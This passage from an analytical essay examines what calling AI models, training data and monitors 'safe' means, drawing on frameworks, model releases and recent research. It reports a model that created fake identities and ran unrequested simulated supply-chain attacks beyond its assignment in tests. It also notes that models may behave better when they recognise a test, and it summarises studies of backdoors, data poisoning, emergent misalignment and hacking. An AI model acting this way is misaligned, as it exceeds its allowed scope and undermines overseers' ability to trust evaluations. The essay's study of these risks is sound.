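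Developers can define inability with a measurable threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives one for cyberattacks in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer. A model reaches the threshold if testers, using their best efforts, can get it to succeed half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer can rely on inability until a model reaches the threshold, and must then add safeguards such as identity checks, monitoring and trained refusals.

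For some harms, developers have already had to stop arguing that their models are safe because they are incapable of causing them. METR notes that by August 2025, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all, as a precaution, treated their models as possibly past the threshold for biological weapons. They had no proof that the models could give dangerous help, but they could no longer confidently rule it out.

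### What a model tends not to do

If a model can do the harm, its developer may argue that the model is disposed not to. OpenAI makes this kind of claim about GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for Astra.

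Socket, a security company, reports those last figures in its account of the launch, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and contrasts them with less favorable results from independent evaluators. OpenAI also published the independent results in the technical document that accompanied the release. In those tests, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with a piece of software to reach everyone who relies on it.

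The two sets of results needn't contradict each other. A disposition is a tendency across many situations, and each test samples only some of them. A result of 0 per cent supports the claim that Astra stays within its limits in situations like those in that test. OpenAI acknowledges that "evaluation awareness" limits what can be concluded from its results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In a separate overview, OpenAI accepts that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

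Even a well-tested disposition may not survive fine-tuning. Samwald and colleagues therefore want developers to show that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how they plan to release the model. Trained refusals are much weaker evidence of safety for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, which a user of the company's website cannot do. METR's hypothetical developer promises not to publish the weights of any model past its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

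### Astra with its classifiers off

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Astra completed an unrequested, simulated supply-chain attack against targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

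Switching off the classifiers was deliberate. AISI did the same in an earlier exercise with seven models, and also gave them internet access, to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. The resulting figures describe a model without one of its usual safeguards, so they are not an estimate of how often the released product attacks anyone. With the classifiers on, the rate might fall nearly to zero, or only a little if the classifiers mostly catch dangerous requests and miss dangerous acts that no user requested.

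The 29.2 per cent figure also combines ability with disposition, because a run counts only if the model both starts the attack and finishes it. Astra may have scored higher than Sol because it is more inclined to attack, because it is better at attacking, or both. This could partly explain why Astra looks better than Sol in OpenAI's figures and worse in AISI's. An auditor could fairly use the AISI result to challenge a claim that Astra is disposed to stay within its assignment. To challenge a claim about the finished product, the auditor would also need to know what the classifiers catch.

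### One model released under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a layer of settings applied when the model runs, separate from the weights.

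Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The imaginary developer in METR's framework similarly plans to send risky requests from users who haven't proved their identity to a model below the threshold.

The claim that Fable 5 is safe for the general public must be partly a claim about its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that without them, people could misuse the model's cybersecurity capabilities to cause serious damage, so "safe" can't mean that the underlying model is incapable of serious harm. The model's disposition can't explain the difference between the two releases either, if they share the same weights. Somebody who knows only the weights therefore can't tell whether Fable 5 is safe for the general public.

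The safeguards in turn depend on an inability claim about a different model. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. If someone found a way to make Opus 4.8 perform much better, such as better prompting, the protection around Fable 5 would weaken even though Fable 5 had not changed. A safety case for Fable 5 would therefore need evidence about both models.

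### Whether safety is a property of a model at all

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people look for safety in the wrong place when they look for it in models. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. Its argument has five steps:

1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on facts outside the text. A phishing email may mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. Only the attachment is malicious.
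2. The model usually lacks those facts, and an adversary can easily withhold them, for example by adding the attachment later.
3. The model therefore can't tell the harmful request from the harmless one, and can prevent the misuse only by refusing every request of that kind.
4. Refusing them all usually costs too much. A model that was certain never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.
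5. So, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety by looking at the model alone, and the main defences against misuse must be outside it.

The exceptions are outputs that are wrong whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, but a reader persuaded them to withdraw the example. A request doesn't show a model whether the people involved consented. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse, and they still see some use in testing and training models for safety.

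The second and third steps concern how a model decides what to answer, so the argument is mainly about disposition. It is a strong argument that no amount of refusal training can prevent every misuse, because some misuse looks exactly like proper use. The fourth step is a matter of degree. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious and admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests, but reports that they trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Handing a request to a weaker model also inconveniences an honest user less than refusing it outright. Restricting Mythos 5 to selected organisations supports the fifth step, because it establishes who is asking, which the model can't work out for itself.

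One critic replied that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong in the system or its deployment context, and choosing where to intervene takes judgement, so the critic found a general rule against either kind unhelpful. This is sensible advice for developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it. But it doesn't establish that safety is a property of the model, because changing the model could make a system safer even if only the system can be safe or unsafe.

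### A model too weak to do the harm

Jeffrey Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, makes the stronger claim that only systems, not their components, can be safe or unsafe. He compares a model to a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its patient records on a single disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk could be part of a safe system if the hospital kept copies of the records on disks in three distant data centres. In his view, calling the disk safe makes no more sense than calling one number heavier than another.

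A hypothetical model that can only complete short, simple sentences is a good test of these positions. Leaving aside what it might do in combination with other models, it can't help anybody make a nerve agent, whatever tools it has and whoever is using it. An engineer can establish that the model is safe with regard to that harm before anyone has described the system it will be part of. The model can't be misused to cause that harm, though Narayanan and Kapoor write that the answer to whether a model can be misused is always yes.

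The example of the very weak model counts against the claim that components can never be safe or unsafe, but only once the harm is specified. Snover imagines a model that decides whether pictures show hot dogs, where a mistake hurts nobody, and then imagines the same model recommending diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them. The very weak model would also be dangerous there, because it is weak. Inability protects people from harms that take skill to cause but can expose them to harms that come from incompetence, so it isn't enough to justify calling the model safe without qualification.

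This also refines the focal reading, which requires the author to name the system. If an inability claim is strong enough to hold in any setting, the author can write "any system" instead of naming one, but must still name the harm. The definition still refers to what happens when people use a system, so the weak model isn't a counterexample to the focal reading.

To follow Snover's own advice, engineers would have to make something like a claim about components. He asks AI researchers to give engineers failure rates and thresholds, like those in a hard disk's specifications, so that engineers can design around a model's flaws. An engineer could then say that a model stays within its limit for a particular system, and that statement could be true or false. Snover would prefer not to call such a model "safe", and that may be wise, but an auditor would check the same facts whether or not the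 word was used.

### Safe models in the EU's Code of Practice

European officials already receive reports in which "safe model" is a technical term. The safety chapter of the EU's code is, as the European Commission notes, relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. It contains definitions of a "safe reference model" and a "similarly safe or safer model", each with regard to one systemic risk at a time, such as the risk of enabling large cyberattacks. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, a model may count as a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

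- Its developer put it on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Alternatively, the developer completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The company that wants to use it for comparison knows enough about how it works, what it can do and what safeguards it has.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

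A model that qualifies through the full assessment is safe in a sense close to Guide 51's definition. The alternative based on release date is much weaker. An older model can qualify without anyone having judged its risks acceptable, provided that the company understands the model and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Two models can therefore both be called "safe reference models" on very different evidence.

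A newer model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The developer may disregard a small gain in capability that doesn't materially add to the risk. The benchmarks measure capability, so the second condition treats safety largely as inability. This suits the Code's purpose because EU law defines systemic risk in terms of a model's high-impact capabilities. But the same condition would be a poor test for an assistant that gives medical advice, since a less capable model may well be more dangerous in that role.

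In these comparisons, "model" means a single version with its own tools and safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights but would presumably be two versions. If Fable 5 were a safe reference model for cyberattacks, Mythos 5 would not necessarily be similarly safe, because Anthropic has lifted safeguards relevant to that risk in Mythos 5.

The comparison may hold less of the setting fixed than this suggests. One copy of the chapter lists "affordances" among the differences to consider. These include access to tools, how a company releases the model and how many people use it. The web copy, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, omits affordances. Both copies rule out the label if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased, so a developer who gave the model a million new users would probably have to consider that change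 under either wording.

The Code also includes more in its definition of a safe model than the example safety case does. Its list of safety measures includes filters on a model's answers and limits on who may use it, which the example safety case covers in separate claims about the monitor and the deployment context. An author who copied the finding that "the model is safe" from a report to the AI Office into the example safety case would risk counting the monitor twice, once as part of the model and once under monitoring. If the monitor failed, two of the four claims would fail together.

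The developer of a model labelled "similarly safe" does not have to arrange the independent external evaluations that the Code otherwise requires. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has up to six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. During that time the newer model can stay on sale, even though the comparison that justified the exemption no longer holds.

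### "No worse than" as a safety claim

Comparative claims are also common outside the Code. Lee and colleagues observe that people often infer that an AI system is safe because it is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline may be an existing human or automated system that nobody formally certified. One of their examples is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. If it makes no more errors than the officials who did the job before, that could be a good reason to adopt it, but those officials may have made too many. Under the EU's Code, developers at least have to name a reference model whose risks they have no reason to think unacceptable.

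Small differences can also build up over a series of comparisons. Suppose an assistant gives one dangerous answer for every 100 dangerous requests, which is the highest tolerable rate. Each new version's rate is 10% higher than the last, too small an increase for a modest test to detect, so each version passes as no worse than its predecessor. After eight new versions, the rate has more than doubled. A developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the original or with the tolerable rate.

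Narayanan and Kapoor recommend instead assessing what they call marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. This is useful for deciding whether to release one more model when many already exist. But each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer could correctly report a small marginal risk while the total risk rose well past what anyone would have accepted at the start.

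## What it means to call training data safe

The example safety case also claims that "the training data are safe". An author could mean at least four things by this.

| What "the data are safe" asserts | How an auditor could check it | Harm it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The content is harmless to read | Read or search the documents | A reader learns how to make a weapon |
| The company may lawfully use the data, which hold no personal information | Check licences and search for names, addresses and medical details | Somebody loses their privacy |
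| Nobody has planted anything in the data | Trace where the documents came from and look for odd patterns | An attacker gives the model a hidden behaviour |
| Training on the data produces a model that does no harm | Train a model and test it | The model's users suffer harm or cause it |

Before anyone trains a model, an auditor can check what the documents contain, who has rights in them and where they came from. Whether training on them produces a harmless model is a separate question about the data's effects. The answer directly affects whether the model can be called safe, so it matters to the assistant's users, who never read the data.

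Since 2025, several groups of researchers have found that training on harmless content can have harmful effects, which complicates the safety case. They have also found that training on unpleasant content sometimes has good effects.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the experiment and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It has five steps:

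1. The experimenters give a model, the "teacher", some trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continue a list of random numbers.
3. They discard any answer that refers to the trait or contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and compare it with a control student that learned from the numbers of a teacher without the trait.

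Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran the owl version on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for *Inoculation Prompting*, with about 30,000 examples. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 10 per cent of the time, and the student 25 per cent. Some effects are far larger. Van der Weijden and colleagues gave a version of Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights, a liking for Donald Trump. Its student named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student.

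Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of episodes in a test involving games. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers did so in at most 7.3 per cent.

A person reading the numbers would find nothing objectionable, and software may not detect much either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher model from control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

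The numbers sometimes contain a statistical trace of the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. These random numbers still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in the small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. An auditor with clean numbers from the same model might therefore notice a difference in frequencies, but couldn't rely on doing so.

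### The same numbers with a different student

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject also moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights have moved. The researchers found no effect between models that started from different weights.

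*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same negative result for Qwen and OLMo models of about seven billion parameters. A Qwen student that learned from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs named dogs in 5.2 per cent of answers, less often than before its training. When OLMo was the student and Qwen the teacher, the largest rise among three animals was from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent.

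Tang and colleagues disagree that the models must match. They did thousands of runs with smaller models under varied training settings, and counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent did, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point, although one student gained 61 points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14 per cent did. Shares this high would very rarely arise by chance, so a shared model isn't strictly necessary. But the effect is usually so much weaker without one that a test of three animals could easily miss it.

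Even a matching teacher and student may show no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral, and some of their Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored.

The training method matters too. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen students at different ranks on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The students mentioned wolves in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 22 per cent at rank 256.

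The system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation, made an even bigger difference. Nief and colleagues trained some students with a prompt that told them they were ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers with that prompt, but in 0.9 per cent with Qwen's usual prompt. An auditor who tried only the usual prompt would have concluded that training on the numbers had no effect.

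Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Treating this as a safeguard would be risky, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

### Insecure code and unusual tastes

Jan Betley and colleagues described a different surprise in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the requests presented it as teaching material.

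The teaching version is the more revealing comparison because its answers contain the same kind of flaws and only the stated reason for wanting them differs. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on it wrote insecure code about as often as the others. The request therefore kept the models from becoming worse in general, but not from learning the flaws. Even that protection was incomplete, since the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", though the original model never did under that prompt.

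A reviewer might reject insecure code on sight but would have no such reason to reject another data set that Tan and colleagues built. It consists of questions about taste and answers that express unpopular preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers and asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment, and replies below 50 counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on the unpopular preferences produced misaligned replies, but fine-tuning on a control data set of popular preferences didn't.

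Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects a hint of ill will in the strange answers and becomes less helpful in general. This explanation is a guess, but the result shows that someone could approve every item in a data set for good reasons and still be wrong about the data set's effect.

### Worse to read, better to train on

Innocent-looking data can make a model worse, and inoculation prompting, a technique that Tan and colleagues propose, can improve a model by adding harmful-looking text to its training data. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example of insecure code, fine-tuned the model, and tested it without the instruction. The model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to general questions.

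The researchers' explanation is that training changes a model most where an answer is surprising. An evil answer is less surprising after an instruction to be evil, so training on it does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. In a simpler test, the researchers trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals.

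Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also discovered the technique at about the same time and gave their paper the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote training requests to ask openly for bad behaviour, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. In four settings, this reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the skills they wanted the model to learn.

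Inoculation can also reduce the harm from training data that someone has tampered with. Tan and colleagues built a data set with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off a behaviour. It contained 6,000 examples of insecure code written in response to requests that included a special string of characters, and 6,000 of secure code written in response to requests without it. A model trained on this data gave misaligned answers when the string appeared. Adding a prompt that described the model as evil only when it sees "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, and the prompt's writer didn't need to know the string. The data still contained the planted examples, so they were as unsafe as before in the sense of having been tampered with.

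The reverse can also happen. Nief and colleagues point out that an attacker could use subliminal learning to poison data by planting lists of numbers that are harmless to read.

Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misaligned answers back even after inoculation, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 misbehaved under several system prompts, including benign ones. The inoculated data may therefore suit a company that writes its model's only system prompt, but be a poor choice for one that lets customers write their own.

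### Toxic posts in pretraining

The experiments so far concern fine-tuning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether developers should remove toxic text from pretraining data. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on a clean collection of web pages mixed with posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so the loss of good data could not explain any difference between the models.

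Li and colleagues then measured how toxic the models' writing was before and after applying several methods for reducing toxicity. One, steering, adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. Another, preference training, shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. The figures below are the toxicity scores they reported, out of 100, on one of their two tests.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
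|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts make the untreated model more toxic, as expected. But after any of the treatments, the model trained on them is less toxic than the clean model, much less with steering and slightly less with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else.

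The bottom row makes the 4chan data look somewhat better than it is, because strong steering damaged that model's general language ability more than the clean model's. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison, because it damaged both models only slightly and almost equally. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10 per cent 4chan data and rose again at higher percentages.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 jailbreak prompts. Under strong steering, 46 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the other. The difference is 15 prompts, too few to support a firm conclusion. All the models were tiny by current standards, so the best proportion for a large commercial model could be quite different, or zero.

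### Taking hazardous biology out

Filtering data can still be useful. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* and got strong results. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full data and some with filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version sent suspect documents from the final stage of training to a classifier, which kept many of the harmless ones.

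O'Brien and colleagues tested the models trained on filtered data with a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Its questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and some can be answered without the relevant knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four choices gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model can't compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

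Filtering also held up against fine-tuning attacks for much longer than other safeguards usually do. An attacker with the weights can generally undo trained refusals or knowledge suppression with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about the hazardous topics for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the suppression methods they used for comparison.

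They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Getting good text to train on may be harder. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

Filtering failed, however, when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a suppression method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, did prevent this. No model withstood an attack that combined further fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt.

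For the online assistant, this means that the company could weaken its safety case without changing the filtered training data. If it connects the assistant to a search engine a year after release, the model can read about nerve agents whenever a search finds a page on them. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may add little to what that person can already do. It could still help someone who finds the page but can't understand it.

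O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of deliberately false biology, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge even further. Instead, fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing, without teaching them any true facts. If so, the data did no real harm, but a developer who relied on the test would have concluded that it was harmful.

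### Why filtering works for some things

Removing hazardous biology from training data makes a model safer, but removing toxic posts can make it harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees them has little from which to infer it. A propensity such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime doesn't depend on any particular document, and a model can develop it in many ways. The model may also need examples of bad behaviour before developers can train it to avoid that behaviour.

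The proposal fits most of the evidence. A love of owls, a tendency to hack and a general nastiness are all propensities, and all of them came from data that didn't mention them. But *Beyond Owls* reports that subliminal learning also raised a model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. This result doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because counting letters is a skill and not a body of facts. It does give a developer some reason to worry about using text from an unfiltered model to train a filtered one, even if the text never mentions biology.

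In the example safety case, a claim that the filter removed instructions for making weapons supports an inability claim about the model, but it gives hardly any support to a claim that the model tends to refuse dangerous requests. The claim about refusals has to rest on how the developer trained the model to refuse them.

### What a claim about data has to add

The experiments with inoculation and the teaching requests show that a reviewer who judges a data set's content piece by piece can easily misjudge the effect of the whole. They don't show that the same data can have different effects, because adding a sentence to every example changes the data.

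Other experiments do keep the data fixed. Training on the same numbers can change a student model a lot if it matches the teacher that generated them, and hardly at all if it doesn't. The rank of the fine-tuning affects how strongly a model comes to prefer wolves. A model trained on 4chan posts is more toxic than one trained without them before steering, but less toxic after it. In each case, knowing everything about the data but nothing about the training wouldn't be enough to tell whether the data were safe in the sense that matters for the model.

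Whether training data is safe also depends on what the model is for. Li and colleagues found that the more 4chan posts a model had learned from, the better it was at recognising toxic text. A company that wants software to moderate a forum might reasonably want those posts in its data, and calling the data "safer" without them would make sense only for a different product.

A claim about data therefore needs a linking premise about training to support a claim about a model. For the online assistant, the premise might be that a model of this design, trained from scratch on the filtered data by the company's method, can't give usable instructions for making a nerve agent unless someone supplies them in the prompt. This premise can be false even if the filter worked perfectly. It also stops covering the assistant if the company adds a search engine or switches to a base model that somebody else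 trained on unfiltered data, so the auditor would need to reassess the claim about the model after either change.

The direct way to support such a premise is to train the model and test it, which is expensive. Developers will be tempted to experiment on small models instead and assume that large ones behave the same way. O'Brien and colleagues call for research on how the effects of filtering change with model size, which suggests that this assumption still needs support.

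### Properties that belong to the data alone

Some claims about data, however, have nothing to do with training. For example, a claim that a collection contains a certain document, or people's medical records, is true or false regardless of the model, the method or the purpose.

Such claims are worth including in a safety case because they are precise and remain true when the model changes. Some of them also support conclusions about harm without any premise about training. For example, if a data set contains no medical records, a thief who copies it will not get anyone's medical history from it.

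Claims that training data is safe are harder to establish than they sound. Pretraining collections can contain hundreds of millions of documents in many languages, and a search for a particular text may miss a translation or a paraphrase. The same facts may also be scattered across other documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so filtering with their list of suspect words also removed a good deal of harmless text.

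An author still needs a premise linking the absence of a document to a claim about the model, but often a modest one. A model can't have memorised a document that was never in its data, though it might piece together the contents from other sources. "The data contain no copy of this recipe" is also clearer than "the data are safe", because the auditor knows exactly what to look for.

The origin of the data also doesn't depend on the later training, but nobody can reliably determine it from the data alone. The lists of numbers in the owl experiments look ordinary, and the important thing about them is that a model with a preference for owls generated them. An auditor would need the company's records to find that out.

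Even knowing which model wrote the data may not be enough to call it safe, because what that model passes on can also depend on the documents it learned from. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents praising bears, which gave them a liking for bears, and then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for each next token. When the praise came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers liked bears about as much but passed on considerably less of the preference. Tang and colleagues conclude that to know what a teacher will pass on, one must examine its training data as well as its behaviour.

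## What it means to call monitoring safe

The filter on the online assistant's training data does its work once, before anybody uses the assistant. The monitor has to work on every answer. An author who writes that "the monitoring is safe" could be claiming any of three things:

- The monitor protects people, because it detects dangerous answers in time and something then stops them.
- The monitor's silence is good evidence, so if it has flagged nothing, probably nothing is wrong.
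- The monitor itself does no harm, such as exposing private conversations or blocking urgent, legitimate questions.

In terms of Aristotle's health example, a monitor that protects people preserves safety, and a monitor is a sign of safety if the absence of an alarm is good evidence that nothing is wrong. A monitor that is merely harmless may neither preserve safety nor be a sign of it.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose that software reads each day's conversations overnight and misses almost nothing. If it flags nothing, that is good evidence that the conversations contained nothing dangerous, but the software can't protect people from an answer that a user received the previous afternoon. A monitor that catches dangerous answers about chemistry but none about explosives protects a lot of people, but a lack of alerts about explosives isn't evidence that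 there were no dangerous answers about them. A monitor that is switched off does no harm but has no benefit. OpenAI uses both classifiers in the running system and "offline detection" against cyberattacks, so one product's monitoring may need several separate claims.

### How engineers describe failures of protective devices

Engineers have long made claims about devices that monitor other machinery, such as a detector that closes a valve when gas leaks. The main standard for electronic devices of this kind is IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Its basic terms appear in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of the first edition's definitions. Lundteigen and Rausand quote the newer definition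 of a safe failure in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, and *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) explains dangerous failures.

- A safe state is the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved".
- A safety function is a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event.
- A safe failure sets off the safety function when nothing called for it, or makes this more likely.
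- A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from responding to a real hazard.
- A dangerous failure is "detected" if the device's diagnostics reveal it, and "undetected" if they don't.

For the online assistant, one safety function is to block any answer that contains usable instructions for making a weapon. The safe state is one in which no user receives such an answer. If the monitor blocks a harmless answer, that is a safe failure. If it crashes and an alarm alerts the staff, that is a dangerous detected failure. If it runs normally but doesn't recognise the instructions, that is a dangerous undetected failure.

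These terms fit the focal view of "safe" well, because their senses differ but all lead back to freedom from unacceptable risk. IEC takes its definition of safety from Guide 51, defines a safe state in terms of safety, and defines both a safety function and a safe failure in terms of a safe state.

Whether a failure is safe also depends on what the device is for. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* gives the example of a toxic gas meter that reads slightly low, which is dangerous because it can delay the alarm. In an oxygen meter, where the danger is too little gas, the same error would set off the alarm early and count as safe. An engineer therefore can't classify the failure from the circuit alone.

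### The safe failure fraction

Engineers sometimes summarise a device's failures with a number called the safe failure fraction. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Architectural Constraints*, give the formula:

Safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

Each term is a failure rate. If a device has 40 safe failures, 50 dangerous detected failures and 10 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, the fraction is (40 + 50) ÷ (40 + 50 + 10), or 90 per cent.

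More than half of the failures behind that 90 per cent are dangerous by definition. They are not "safe failures", yet they count towards the "safe failure fraction", so "safe" has two meanings in one formula. They are counted because staff who know about a failure can shut down the equipment or repair the device. Lundteigen and Rausand ask under what conditions a dangerous detected failure is safe, and the answer must depend on what happens after detection. The case study in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assumes that a failed channel stays failed until the repair is finished, with nothing to compensate in the meantime. Users are similarly unprotected if the company keeps the assistant running while it repairs a crashed monitor.

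The fraction also says nothing about how often a device fails. The table compares the original device with three others.

| Device | Safe | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected | Safe failure fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 40 | 50 | 10 | 90% |
| Many more false alarms | 940 | 50 | 10 | 99% |
| One-tenth as many failures | 4 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Few failures, none detected | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

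The device with many more false alarms gets the best score, though it leaves people unprotected just as often as the original. The last device gets the worst score, though it has half as many dangerous undetected failures. IEC uses the score to limit the "safety integrity level", a grade from 1 to 4, that a device can be given. Under the rules Lundteigen and Rausand describe, a single complex device can be given at most level 2 with a score of 90 per cent, but level 3 with 99 per cent. The device must also meet a separate target for dangerous failures, so extra false alarms alone wouldn't qualify it for the higher level.

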